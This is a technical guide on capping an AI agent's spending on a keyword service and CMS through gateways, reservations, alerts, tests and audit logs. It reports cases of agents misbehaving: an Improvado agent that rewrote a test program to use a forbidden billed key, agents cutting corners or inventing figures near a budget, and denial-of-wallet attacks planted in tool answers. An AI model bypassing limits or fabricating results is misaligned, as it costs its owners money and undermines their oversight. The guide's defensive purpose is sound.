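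A hosted CMS may count the agent's calls towards the same total as the calls that load pages for visitors. Contentful's *Usage limits* (2026) lists one monthly total for calls that edit, preview or deliver content. The Free plan includes 100,000 calls, and Contentful's *Usage alerts* warns that reaching that number blocks delivery until the end of the month. The Lite plan includes a million calls and charges $5 for each further million, without a cap. Premium customers don't pay per call.

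The retailer's normal work would barely affect these totals. If each task makes 50 calls to the CMS, 330 tasks make 16,500 a month, less than 2% of the Lite allowance. An agent stuck in a loop is a more serious problem. Contentful's *Technical Limits* lists a maximum of 7 editing calls a second on the Free plan, and a loop running at that rate could block the website in about four hours. On Lite, which allows 10 a second, a loop running at full speed for a whole month would add only about $125 to the bill. The retailer needs Premium anyway for field-level permissions, so it faces neither problem.

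Contentful also sets separate per-second limits for editing and delivery. A busy agent can't slow page delivery by using up the editing limit, but it competes for that limit with automations and other programs that write to the same space.

Giving the agent its own credential doesn't always give it its own limit. At Kontent.ai, another hosted CMS, all the keys for one environment share a limit of 2,000 calls a minute, according to Kontent.ai's *technical limits*. Previews and uncached page requests both count toward that limit, so an agent that repeatedly fetches previews could slow the website.

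Sanity's *Plans and payments* describes separate quotas for direct requests and for requests through its delivery network. On the Free plan, using up either quota blocks both kinds of request, and content stops loading on the website. On paid plans, Sanity keeps the site running and bills for the excess. Strapi suspends a Free project until the next month if it exceeds its limits, according to *Cloud billing & usage*.

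Sanity also counts a draft as a separate document, so a site with 3,000 published pages and a draft of each has 6,000 documents. On the Free and Growth plans, nobody can create more drafts once the project reaches its document quota. A long review backlog could therefore stop both the agent and the editors from starting new work.

### Three limits for the retailer

The retailer's agent normally uses 40 queries a task, 600 a day and 13,200 a month. If the retailer reserves 2,000 of its 20,000 monthly queries for staff, the agent can use up to 18,000, 36% more than usual. Without smaller limits, a loop sending two queries a second would use the full monthly allowance in under three hours.

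| Limit | Queries | Share of the allowance | Time until it stops the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per task | 100 | 0.5% | 50 seconds |
| Per day | 1,000 | 5% | Just over 8 minutes |
| Per month | 18,000 | 90% | 2½ hours |

The task limit of 100 queries isn't enough on its own, because 330 tasks that each reach it would use 33,000 queries. A fault that keeps starting new tasks could also use many times the task limit in one day. The daily limit of 1,000 contains such a fault, but reaching it on 22 days would use 22,000 queries, more than the whole monthly allowance. The monthly limit is therefore needed to protect the staff's share.

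With a daily limit of 1,000, the agent can have up to 12 bad days in a month, each using 400 queries more than normal, and still have enough for normal work on the others. Dividing 18,000 by 22 weekdays would give a daily limit of 818. That would make the monthly limit unnecessary if the agent worked only on weekdays, but it would block a busy day even after several quiet ones.

The 2,000 queries are safe only if a program refuses the agent's 18,001st query, because the supplier counts all queries on the subscription together. Staff can also use up the agent's share. If they run 8,000 queries by the 20th, the agent can run at most 12,000 that month, even if its own limit is higher. The same program should therefore count staff queries too, or the retailer should at least check their total each week.

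### Why a monthly limit doesn't contain a runaway task

Microsoft argues for per-task limits in a blog post about TokenOps, its system for controlling what agents spend while they run. It says a monthly cap can't stop a runaway task because the total arrives only after the task has finished. This is true when the total comes from a late bill. If the supplier counts each query immediately, a monthly cap can stop the task, but only after it has used up everyone's remaining queries for the month.

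Microsoft also points out that a cap usually applies to a credential, while the spending comes from individual tasks. If 330 tasks share one credential, the cap doesn't show whether the spending came from one broken task or many normal ones. TokenOps gives each task an identifier and adds up its costs in a shared record, which a program checks before every call.

When a task reaches about 80% of its budget, TokenOps switches it to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with the information it already has. If the next call might not fit in the remaining budget, TokenOps shortens the call or stops the task. At the limit, it refuses all further calls until a person resumes the task. Other rules end a task after too many steps or when the same action keeps producing the same result. Ordinary code, not the model, applies all these rules.

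An early version had a bug that the retailer could easily repeat. Two agents worked on the same task in separate processes and each kept its own count, so a $2 limit allowed up to $4. If the retailer's agent can start helper agents, their queries have to count towards the original task's limit. The program that runs the agent should assign the task identifiers, because an agent that could create its own would get another 100 queries each time it did so.

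In Microsoft's 27 trials, the average cost per task fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of tasks that finished within the limit rose from 18 to 26. The trials are few, and Microsoft ran them on its own system. Microsoft also acknowledges that a task can finish within the limit and still give a wrong answer. The results are therefore better evidence that such controls reduce waste than that they preserve quality.

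AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* similarly recommends automatic cutoffs for each reasoning cycle, task and day.

### Retries, repeated queries and stored answers

A retry limit keeps small faults from using up the task limit. The retailer could allow two retries per query, with a longer wait before each, and count every attempt towards the 100. Khan (2026) warns in *Token Budgets* that a loop costing a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices.

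Some errors should never trigger a retry. OpenAI returns error 429 when a customer reaches a hard spending limit, but many services use the same number for "too many requests, try again shortly". A program that checks only the number may keep retrying until the next month. OpenAI's message also contains a more specific code, such as "project_spend_limit_exceeded", which the retailer's program should check for. Sanity returns error 402 when a plan runs out.

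The program can save the answer to each query and return the saved copy when the agent repeats the query. Eight variants of one shoe probably need many of the same phrases. If a quarter of the agent's queries are repeats, saved answers would spare 3,300 queries a month. The copies should expire when the supplier updates its figures, and the retailer should check that its contract allows it to store them. The program can ignore capitalization and extra spaces when it compares queries, but it shouldn't ignore word order, because "trail shoes waterproof" may have different figures from "waterproof trail shoes".

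A check for identical queries misses an agent that changes the wording each time. *AI Agent Cost Explosions and How We Fixed Them with Quota Governance*, on tianpan.co, describes an agent that responded to errors by trying slightly different parameters. It made 2.3 million paid calls, which cost $47,312. The account is unverified and gives the duration as both six hours and a whole weekend, but the fault is plausible. A rule that ended the task after five failed or empty answers in a row, regardless of the queries' wording, would have stopped the agent.

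### Alerts and permission to raise a limit

An alert only notifies someone, while a hard limit blocks the next call. OpenAI offers customers both, but according to its *Spend limits*, spending can slightly exceed even the hard limit because enforcement isn't instantaneous.

Alerts can also arrive too late. Contentful sends them at 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% of the monthly call allowance, but it checks usage only once a day. If the keyword service checked once a day too, the loop could use the whole allowance between two checks. Contentful's alerts go only to the organisation's owners and administrators, who may not know what the agent was doing that day.

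In normal use, the retailer's agent has used half of its 18,000 queries by the end of the 15th working day. An alert at that point would go out every month, and people would soon ignore it. An alert at 75%, or 13,500 queries, is more useful because a normal month ends at 13,200. The retailer should also set a daily alert at 800 queries, a third above normal use, and send it to the editor who assigns the tasks and the person who can pause the agent.

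The agent must not be able to raise its own limits, so its credential shouldn't give access to billing or quota settings. The retailer should name someone responsible for the subscription to raise them, plus a deputy for holidays, rather than leave the decision to an editor with a deadline. Any increase should apply to one task or one day and then expire, because otherwise a limit raised for the winter sale will probably still be in place in spring.

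Suppliers have different rules for raising a limit. Google applies a quota decrease within minutes, but an increase needs approval. Optimizely allows an organisation 200,000 requests a month on its content marketing platform, and customers have to contact support for more (*Rate limits*). A customer on Sanity's Free plan can restore a blocked website immediately by upgrading to Growth, but Growth bills for excess requests instead of blocking them. Growth customers can set alerts, but these never block usage.

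Default limits help customers who never open the settings. In 2025, Sanity gave every organisation a $100 monthly budget for its AI functions and suspended those functions when the budget ran out (Sanity, 2025). It has since moved to a credit system.

### The cost of limits that are too tight

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) had an open model fix small programming errors, with and without a hard token limit that allowed about two attempts. The limit reduced the share of runs that fixed the error from 73.5% to 53.5%, but it also cut the tokens used per fixed error from 13,720 to 1,179.

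Without the limit, a quarter of the runs continued until they hit a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. These runs account for nearly all of the average use, so most of the savings probably came from stopping attempts that were making no progress. On a smaller set of tasks, the success rate was 63% with a limit of one attempt, 71% with two and 82% with four. This suggests setting the limit well above what a normal task needs, so that it still stops the worst runs but interrupts fewer useful ones.

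The retailer's limit of 100 is two and a half times the average, but the average doesn't show how much usage varies between tasks. If one task in ten legitimately needs 120 queries, the limit would interrupt 33 tasks a month. The retailer should record the queries per task for the first two weeks and look at the largest legitimate tasks before setting the limit. A page with 20 variants may need its own higher limit.

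An interrupted task shouldn't lose work that the retailer has already paid for. After the agent reaches its query limit, it should still be able to use the CMS tools to save its draft and list the phrases it didn't check. The program shouldn't start a task when fewer than 100 queries remain for the day. Otherwise, the day's last task may stop after four of its eight pages.

Agents may also cut corners as a limit approaches. The software company Cognition saw this with a limit on text rather than queries. Its *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to expect to run out of room for text soon, even with plenty left. The model behaved normally when Cognition gave it much more room but let it use only part of it.

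Jiang and Tang (2026) argue in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* that tight budgets can similarly lead agents to skip required checks. In their preliminary experiment, agents broke more rules when tasks were longer and tools were unreliable, but the experiment didn't test tighter budgets, so it supports the argument only indirectly. For the retailer, the agent's likely shortcut is to invent a keyword figure after its queries run out. A program can catch this by comparing the figures in the agent's report with those the service returned.

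### Telling the agent how much is left

Results are mixed on whether agents plan better when they know their remaining budget. The most encouraging come from *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. After each tool call, a short message showed the agent how many calls it had used and how many remained. With a budget of 100 calls per tool, the message raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on one benchmark from 12.6% to 14.6%. Accuracy also rose for the two other models and on the two other benchmarks.

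Liu and colleagues also report that an agent with the message and a budget of 10 did as well as one without it and a budget of 100, while making 40.4% fewer searches and costing 31.3% less. Most of that saving came from the smaller budget. When both agents had a budget of 10, the message raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, but it also raised searches from 7.9 to 8.5 per question and the cost by about 30%.

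Nabi and colleagues found no benefit from telling agents their token limit. They gave some agents a sentence stating the limit and others an irrelevant sentence of similar length, a control that Liu and colleagues lacked. Agents told the limit succeeded in 57.9% of runs and the others in 60.7%, a difference that could be chance. Both groups did better than agents given neither sentence, so part of the improvement that Liu and colleagues saw might come from adding any text at all. But an agent can count its remaining queries more easily than its remaining tokens, and Nabi and colleagues say their result may not carry over to limits that are easier to count.

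Agents often ignore a budget even when they know it. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a budget and a list of tools with prices. On tasks that a cheap search could solve, Claude Sonnet exceeded the budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time. GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem and almost never paid for the expensive research tool. Raising its budget enough to cover that tool increased the tool's use only from 0% to 3%.

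Agents are also poor at predicting what they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models during a task how much more they would use. All five guessed too low more often than too high in all four kinds of task. In runs that eventually failed, after using 60% of the budget, the models still mostly expected to succeed. Even so, stopping a run as soon as the model declared it impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while the success rate fell by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The retailer could let its agent end a task early, but it shouldn't base the limit on the agent's estimate.

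The agent also should not divide one budget among several tasks. *R^3-Bench* (2026) gave models a set of problems with a shared budget. When the budget was tight, models missed solvable problems most often because they had spent the budget on other problems, and accuracy fell from the first problem to the sixth. An agent with 600 queries for 15 product tasks might use most of them on the first few tasks.

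The retailer can easily test the message. For two weeks, half the tasks could show the agent its remaining queries, and the other half could show a neutral line of the same length. The retailer could then compare the queries per task and the share of drafts that editors reject to decide whether to keep the message. The hard limits should stay the same for both groups.

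## Stopping a call before it exceeds the budget

Enforcing the retailer's limits of 100 queries per task, 1,000 per day and 18,000 per month requires a gateway, a program that can refuse a query before the keyword service receives it. The gateway runs between the agent and the service, holds the credential and checks every call.

### How a gateway handles one query

When a query arrives, the gateway calculates the most it could cost and checks that amount against all three limits. If the query would break any limit, the gateway refuses it, and the supplier never counts it. Otherwise, the gateway sets the amount aside, which is called a reservation, and sends the query. When the answer arrives, the gateway replaces the reservation with the actual cost, a step called settlement.

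```
handle(query, task):
    cost = the most this query could cost

    in one indivisible step:
        for each limit (task, day, month):
            if spent + reserved + cost > limit: refuse and stop
        add cost to reserved, for all three limits
        record the call as "reserved"

    record the call as "sent"
    send the query with the gateway's credential

    if the answer arrives with its real cost:
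        in one indivisible step:
            subtract cost from reserved
            add the real cost to spent
            record the call as "settled"
        return the answer
    otherwise:
        record the call as "unknown" and keep the reservation
```

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for model tokens that works in the same order. The gateway also withholds each answer from the agent until it has checked that the call had no unexpected side effects.

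The last two lines of the pseudocode handle calls that time out, which the supplier may have counted anyway. If the gateway released the reservation, it could later allow a query that exceeds the supplier's allowance. The gateway therefore treats the query as spent until somebody has checked whether the supplier counted it, and doesn't retry it automatically.

The same problem arises if the gateway crashes, so the gateway records a call as "sent" before sending it. After a restart, it can safely release a call recorded only as "reserved", but a call recorded as "sent" may or may not have reached the supplier. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system for running long-lived agents, applies this rule to every outside action. After a crash, it may request a receipt from the supplier, if the supplier offers one, but it never blindly repeats the call.

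If the keyword supplier lists individual queries in its usage log, the retailer can look up each unknown call there. If the supplier shows only a running total, and colleagues use the same subscription, the retailer can't tell from the total what happened to one query. The simplest option is then to leave the query counted as spent, since it is only one of 20,000. Investigating makes more sense for a service where a single call costs several euros.

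### Five workers and 100 queries

Suppose the agent has 100 queries left for the day, and five copies of it, called workers, start at the same moment. Each wants to send a batch of 40. If each worker checks the total and then sends its batch, all five see 100 queries remaining and conclude that 40 will fit. Together they use 200, even though each one checked first, because the total they checked was out of date by the time they sent their batches.

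With reservations, the same five requests end differently.

| Worker | Available when it asks | Result | Available afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Admitted, 40 reserved | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | Admitted, 40 reserved | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | Refused | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | Refused | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | Refused | 20 |

The workers use 80 queries, and 20 remain. If the gateway reserved one query at a time instead of a whole batch, the total would still stay within 100, but each of the five workers might get about 20 answers, and none would finish its batch.

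Putting the check and the reservation in one database transaction doesn't always make them indivisible, because some databases' default settings let two transactions read the same old total. The developer can lock the total while the gateway checks it, or use a single command that adds 40 only if the result stays within the limit. The totals also have to be in one place, because two copies of the gateway with separate counts would double the limit, like the early bug in Microsoft's TokenOps.

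### What the gateway knows in advance

For the retailer's keyword service, the reservation is exact because every query uses one unit. If the service instead used one unit per returned row, the gateway could cap the rows in each request and reserve that many units. A request for up to 50 rows would reserve 50 units, and if only 12 rows came back, settlement would free the other 38.

Model tokens are harder to budget because nobody knows beforehand how long the model's answer will be. The gateway can count the tokens in the request, at least roughly, and add the maximum length it allows for the answer. For a request of 6,000 tokens with an answer limit of 2,000, it reserves 8,000. If the answer uses 500, the gateway frees the remaining 1,500.

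A gateway that reserves budget only for the visible answer can set aside far too little, because many models generate hidden reasoning before they answer and suppliers bill for it. Khan puts this reasoning at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer and advises customers to limit it first through the supplier's own setting.

### Sixty-three budget overruns

Khan's catalogue, published in June 2026, is the most detailed record of agents exceeding their budgets. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of the 167 candidates. Users had reported an overrun in 63 of the 110. In another 28, a project's developers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. The remaining 19 were feature requests and borderline cases.

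Most of the reported losses are modest. The largest was about $2,150, and another user spent $235 in four days because of a fault in Claude Code. Developers often fixed such faults within a day or two of a report, but by then at least one user had already paid. Khan found no case where someone caught an overrun before it cost money, partly because the study relied on reports, and people rarely file one when they haven't lost money.

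The catalogue can't be used to estimate how often overruns happen. Khan chose projects partly because their users had complained about costs, and nobody knows how many people used the same software without trouble. It also includes no closed products. As a check, Khan selected 20 other projects by popularity alone and found similar reports in 12. This suggests that the problem is widespread among projects, but it doesn't measure the risk per user or per task, and only one person classified those reports.

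The figures on causes need caution too. A second person independently classified the entries, and Khan measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.837 for whether an entry was a fault, a developer's admission or a feature request, but only 0.44 for what had caused the problem. (Khan writes elsewhere in the paper that nobody rechecked the causes, which contradicts the second figure.) Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, followed by poor visibility of costs with 22. Parallel or delegated work accounts for 11. With agreement this weak, another reader might well count quite differently, so the retailer shouldn't use these numbers to decide which fault to guard against first.

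### Parallel spending with and without a lock

Khan also reproduced the parallel race with a real model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Three workers shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call actually cost 23 units, so the budget covered only two calls.

| How the workers shared the budget | Runs over budget | Calls completed per run | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, call, then record | 30 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
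| Reserve under a lock, then call | 0 of 30 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
| Budget of 60 split into three fixed shares | 0 of 30 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Budget of 100 split into three fixed shares | 0 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 69 |

The model settings made the 30 runs nearly identical, so they amount to one clear demonstration and don't provide a failure rate for real systems. The unlocked version exceeded the budget only when three calls together cost more than the budget. With a budget of 100, the same faulty program would have stayed within it and looked correct.

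The two middle rows show how cautious limits can block calls that the budget could cover. Each call used 23 units, but the gateway reserved 31 because the actual usage wasn't known in advance. Two reservations came to 62, just over the budget, so the gateway refused the second worker even though both calls would have fitted. If that worker had waited for the first call to settle, 37 units would have been free, enough for its reservation. A short queue is therefore often better than an immediate refusal. With fixed shares, no calls ran because each worker had only 20 units, too few for even one reservation.

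Khan's software is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects programs that use the same budget twice. This protects against a developer forgetting the lock, but it doesn't make the limit stricter. A locked counter in Python also had no overruns with parallel workers, and a four-line counter was enough for a single agent. Khan's protection works only within one running program, so the retailer needs a shared database anyway.

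Many popular tools don't reserve budget before a call. In another experiment, Khan gave a single agent a faulty task and a two-cent budget, and tried five common arrangements. Three limited the number of steps instead of the cost. The other two added up the cost but checked it only after each call returned. All five went over budget in every run, while the version with reservations never did. Before relying on a product's "budget" setting, the retailer should find out whether it blocks a call that would exceed the budget or only checks the cost afterwards.

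### The price of reserving too much

A reservation for model tokens has to be higher than the likely cost, or it won't protect the budget. Khan tested this deliberately and also by accident, when a Python simulation of the same method overspent with models from two suppliers because its estimates were too low.

Over 5,190 calls, Khan's default estimate averaged 6.2 times the real cost. The median was 2.5 times, so a minority of calls with very high estimates pulled up the average. Adjusting the estimate based on earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Asking the supplier for an exact token count before each call brought the estimate within about 10% of the real cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

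Reserving more than a call needs doesn't raise the bill, because settlement frees what the call didn't use. But it can force the agent to stop while there is still money in the budget. In a trial with 40 small tasks and a budget of five cents, Khan's gateway served 22 tasks and refused 18 after spending about four cents, because the remaining money was less than the next reservation. Customers who pay in advance also have to keep more money in the account.

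The retailer's keyword queries have a fixed price, so none of this affects them. For the model tokens, the retailer could start with a high estimate and then count the calls the gateway blocks while money remains. Lowering the estimate is risky if nobody has checked the longest requests, which are most likely to exceed it.

### Why billing alerts arrive late

In July 2026, InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* described two incidents at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in which the only warning came from the bill.

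In May, someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a network that hobbyists run for practice. The agent chose five large servers, each with 48 processor cores. It then applied its own setup file repeatedly, each time creating another copy of the whole arrangement. The owner noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

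The other victim was a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models. The bill for one day was $14,000. The agency needed only a small, cheap model for a chatbot, but its keys gave access to every model.

AWS's budget alerts use billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. If the thieves spent at an even pace of almost $10 a minute, they would have passed a $100 threshold after about ten minutes, but the alert could have come most of a day later. An automatic action that shuts off access at a threshold has the same delay because it uses the same data.

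AWS's activity log records a call within minutes, long before its cost appears in the billing data. InfoQ therefore recommends alerts on calls, such as the creation of a large server. It also says existing controls would have blocked the calls in both incidents. That is plausible for the large servers, which an account can forbid outright. For the stolen keys, forbidding the expensive models would have reduced the loss, but without a cap, thieves could still have run up a bill on the cheap one.

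The retailer's gateway doesn't have this delay, because it counts each query as it passes through. It can send the daily alert within seconds of the 800th query. But it counts only the queries that go through it.

### A second way to the same service

Improvado, which sells marketing-data software, describes how one of its own agents got around a limit. The company's subscription covered the benchmark tests it was running, so another run should have cost nothing. A file on the same machine contained a different key, billed per call, and one line in the agent's instructions prohibited using it.

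One night, when the agent couldn't complete a run in the intended way, it rewrote part of the test program to reach the same models through the forbidden key. By morning it had spent $1,768. Over five runs, charges to the key reached $4,167. The key had no spending cap or alert. Because 161 scripts shared it, the charges were hard to trace afterwards.

Improvado then removed the key from the file and reports that daily spending fell by 99.4%, from about $278 to less than $2. The $278 is an average from the days of the spike, so some of the drop may reflect the end of the tests. The company also sells software that enforces spending limits, and nobody outside it has confirmed the account. Even so, the PocketOS agent got around an obstacle in the same way.

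A spending limit works only if the agent has no other route to the service. A perfect gateway would have made no difference at Improvado, because the agent would still have had the second key. Tight limits may make an agent more likely to look for another route, since they block it more often. The gateway's refusal should therefore remind the agent to save its draft and list the phrases it didn't check. This reminder helps an agent that is trying to finish its work, but it won't stop one that keeps looking for another route.

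The retailer's other routes probably include these:

- the old keyword-service key, which people may have copied into scripts, spreadsheets and laptops
- the supplier's website, if the agent can use a browser in which an editor is logged in
- the supplier's own MCP server, if somebody has connected it directly to the agent
- a second subscription in another department
- any tool that lets the agent create a new key

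The simplest way to close the first route is to create a new key for the gateway and revoke the old one. Some scripts will stop working because they used copies of the old key that nobody had listed. If the supplier can restrict a key to certain network addresses, the retailer should allow only the gateway's, so that a stolen copy won't work from anywhere else. Colleagues' scripts can then use the gateway too.

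### Attacks that run up the bill

A denial-of-wallet attack uses inputs crafted to run up the victim's bill. An attacker can do this without a stolen key by controlling some text that the agent reads, such as a tool's response.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied tools that return far too much text. Each time the agent calls the model, its program normally sends the whole conversation again, including earlier tool answers, and the supplier bills for all of it. One inflated answer therefore costs money on every later call. If the conversation starts with P tokens and each tool answer adds T, then N calls process

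N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

tokens of input. With P and T both at 1,000, ten calls process 55,000 tokens and twenty process 210,000. Doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the cost, so the attacker also tries to keep the agent going, for example by ending each answer with "continue on page 2".

The tests covered six kinds of attack on six families of models. Some attacks changed the format of the padding, started small and grew, or sent the agent from one tool to another. One asked for long answers, because suppliers usually charge more for output than for input. Of 69 attack sessions with a known price, 51 cost more than $0.10. The most expensive cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive normal session. Zhang and colleagues also report that one session processed 14,293 times as much input as its first call. That number is less useful, because the first call was tiny and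 even normal sessions processed up to about 200 times as much input as their first call.

A $3.40 loss is small for a retailer, but the tests ended after a limited number of steps, and an agent that runs every night could encounter the same tool 330 times a month. By following the instruction to continue, the agent can also use up keyword queries, which cost the retailer more to replace.

#### What the four limits caught

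Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that checks four things before a tool's answer goes back to the model: the size of the conversation, how fast it is growing, how many tool calls the agent has made and how much the session has cost. The defence stopped all 41 recorded attacks they replayed, at each of three levels of strictness. In live tests, it stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and the model suppliers' own size limits stopped the other two. The replays are weaker evidence than the live tests because a recorded attack can't react to the defence. The limit on growth was responsible for most of the stops, and it wrongly stopped only 2 of 1,050 normal sessions.

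The cost limit blocks further calls only once the total has passed it, so the call that crosses the limit still goes through. With the limit set at $0.10, one replayed attack had cost $0.128 by the time the defence stopped it. Reserving each call's cost before it runs, which this limit doesn't do, would prevent the overrun.

The limits disrupted legitimate work more than those results suggest. A fixed limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 of the longer normal tasks, which took 8 to 12 steps. When the limit applied only if the conversation was also growing suspiciously, it interrupted none of them, though the cost limit still stopped seven.

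Zhang and colleagues tested the cost limit separately on 24 tasks. The agent completed 13 with a fixed limit of $0.10, and 22 when the limit started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 as a program confirmed real progress. The comparison isn't quite fair because the second agent could spend up to 60% more, and they didn't test a fixed limit of $0.16, which might have done as well. Eight of the nine extra successes also came from tasks where the fixed limit had run first, before the supplier had stored the repeated text, which it bills at a lower price once stored.

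Shortening old tool answers costs less than refusing calls. Sessions cost 21% to 36% more when the program kept the full text of earlier answers than when it deleted or summarised them. But when the program deleted them, the agent completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier facts with each of two suppliers. When ordinary code replaced them with short summaries, the agent completed 10 and 11. The retailer's gateway could do something similar by returning only the phrase and its search figures, which would also remove most places where an attacker could hide instructions.

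A tool the retailer uses probably won't come with such limits. Zhang and colleagues searched the code of 3,830 public MCP projects and found signs of at least one of the four limits in only 71. They looked for typical code patterns, so they may have missed some limits. A limit could also be in the program that runs the agent.

#### Budgets that a retry can't renew

Chen and colleagues published a stricter design in November 2026. A program divides each task into fixed steps and gives every step one token budget. Retrying, restarting or renaming a step doesn't renew its budget. The program checks the business system to decide whether a step is complete, regardless of what the agent claims. If a step fails, the agent can draw on a shared reserve of 10% of the total, with at most three attempts.

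They tested this on 127 simulated tasks, mostly in customer service, and compared it with an agent that had the same list of steps but none of these budgets. The table gives the results for a Qwen model at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens saved | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding that stays in the conversation | 22.5% | 57% | 43% |
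| One very large tool answer | 76.9% | 3 points more than with the defence | – |
| Repeated false error messages | 5.1% | 43% | 48% |

When there was no attack, the Qwen agent completed 76% of tasks with or without the defence and used almost the same number of tokens. Under the heaviest padding, the defence reduced task completion by 14 percentage points and token use by less than a quarter, which many businesses would consider a poor trade-off. The defence worked best against a single oversized answer. A plain limit on the size of tool answers might achieve much of the same saving, but the comparison didn't include one.

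With the reserve for failed steps, the agent completed between 55% and 64% of attacked tasks across all intensities, compared with only 21% to 31% without it. A hard stop with no retry would therefore have lost a lot of legitimate work. The retailer can adopt the reserve alone by keeping ten of a task's 100 queries for one restart after a fault. The restart must draw on those ten queries, not on a new allowance.

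### Testing that the limit holds

Most of these tests should use a fake keyword service, a small program that answers like the real one and counts the queries it receives. It costs nothing, and the tester can make it respond slowly, not respond at all, or return false information. Comparing the gateway's total with the fake service's count shows whether any query reached the service without the gateway counting it.

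A faulty gateway can pass the race test if the fake service answers instantly, because the workers may take turns by chance. The tester should delay each answer by a few seconds, release all five workers at once and repeat the test many times. The limit must also be lower than the workers' combined requests. With 200 queries left, five workers requesting 40 each would stay within the limit even without a lock.

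| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Set the limit to five queries and send six | The service receives five |
| With 100 queries left, start five workers that want 40 each | The gateway admits two and refuses three, and the service receives 80 |
| Let the service count a query but never answer | The query stays counted, and the gateway doesn't resend it |
| Stop the gateway just after it has sent a query, then restart it | The totals are intact, and the call is marked "unknown" |
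| Start a query just before midnight and let it finish just after | The query counts once, on the day when the gateway reserved it |
| Invent a new task number from the agent's account | The gateway refuses the query |
| Switch off the gateway's database | The gateway refuses every query |
| Make the service report half the real cost | A comparison with the service's own meter raises an alert |
| Call the real service directly from the agent's machine | The call fails |

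The gateway can't detect false cost reports by itself, because it settles each call at whatever cost the service reports. In a simulation by Khan, a supplier that reported half the real cost caused overspending in 666 of 1,000 sessions, by 14% on average. With a supplier that reported a fifth of the real cost, every session went over budget, by 138% on average. Comparing the totals with the real bill after every three calls reduced this overspending to 593 sessions and an average of 23%. For fixed-price queries, the retailer can make this comparison once a day, provided it knows when the supplier updates its meter.

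After these tests, the retailer should repeat the first test with the real service and a temporary limit of five. If nobody else is using the subscription, the supplier's meter should rise by exactly five. If it rises by more, the service counts something other than calls, or another program is still using the subscription.

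## Recording the agent's actions and undoing them

Permissions and query limits can't prevent errors that an editor approves. Suppose a supplier's sheet gives the washing temperature of some jackets as 86 degrees Fahrenheit, and the agent writes "wash at 86°C" on 50 pages. A customer complains three days later. To repair the pages, the retailer has to know which ones the agent changed, what the text was before and whether anyone has edited them since. That requires an audit trail, a record of who did what, when and on whose behalf, kept where the agent can't alter it.

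### What each record contains

| Field | Use after an incident |
|---|---|
| Time, in one time zone | Puts records from the CMS, the gateway and the supplier in order |
| Agent account | Separates the agent's edits from colleagues' |
| Person it acted for | Shows whom to ask about the request |
| Task number | Leads to the other pages from the same faulty task |
| Tool and arguments | Show exactly what the agent requested |
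| Content before and after | Allows a restore, and reveals later edits |
| Approval | Shows who read which version |
| Queries reserved and spent | Allows a comparison with the supplier's meter |
| Result, including refusals | Shows whether the call took effect |

For the trail shoe's page, a record could look like this:

```
time             2026-11-17 10:42:07 UTC
agent account    agent-product-pages
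acting for       m.keller (editor)
task             T-0214
tool             update_entry
arguments        entry trail-shoe-01, field description, language en
content before   version 8: "Light trail shoe with a water-resistant upper ..."
content after    version 9: "Trail shoe for wet weather ..."
approval         pending
queries          6 reserved, 5 settled, 1 unknown (Q-5511 to Q-5516)
result           saved
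```

The queries line covers every query the agent ran since the task's previous save, so it links the new description to six of the month's 20,000 queries. The query count per page is approximate because variants of a shoe share phrases, but the total per task is exact. When an editor publishes version 9, the log gains a second record with the editor's name.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If the log omits approvals, nobody can establish afterwards whether an editor read every page before publication. Omitting refused calls causes a similar problem. A log of only successful calls would show that the agent scheduled a page, but not that the CMS had refused to let it publish the same page a minute earlier.

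*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers also record the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. This reasoning can help explain a mistake, but it is generated text and takes up a lot of space. The retailer could keep it in a separate file for a month.

### Who writes the log

The gateway should write the log, because an agent's own report omits whatever the agent didn't detect, such as the ten deleted images at Wbcom Designs. An attacker who controls the agent could also make it leave things out. The retailer's gateway handles only keyword queries so far. The agent's CMS calls need to go through it too, or someone will have to match two logs by time.

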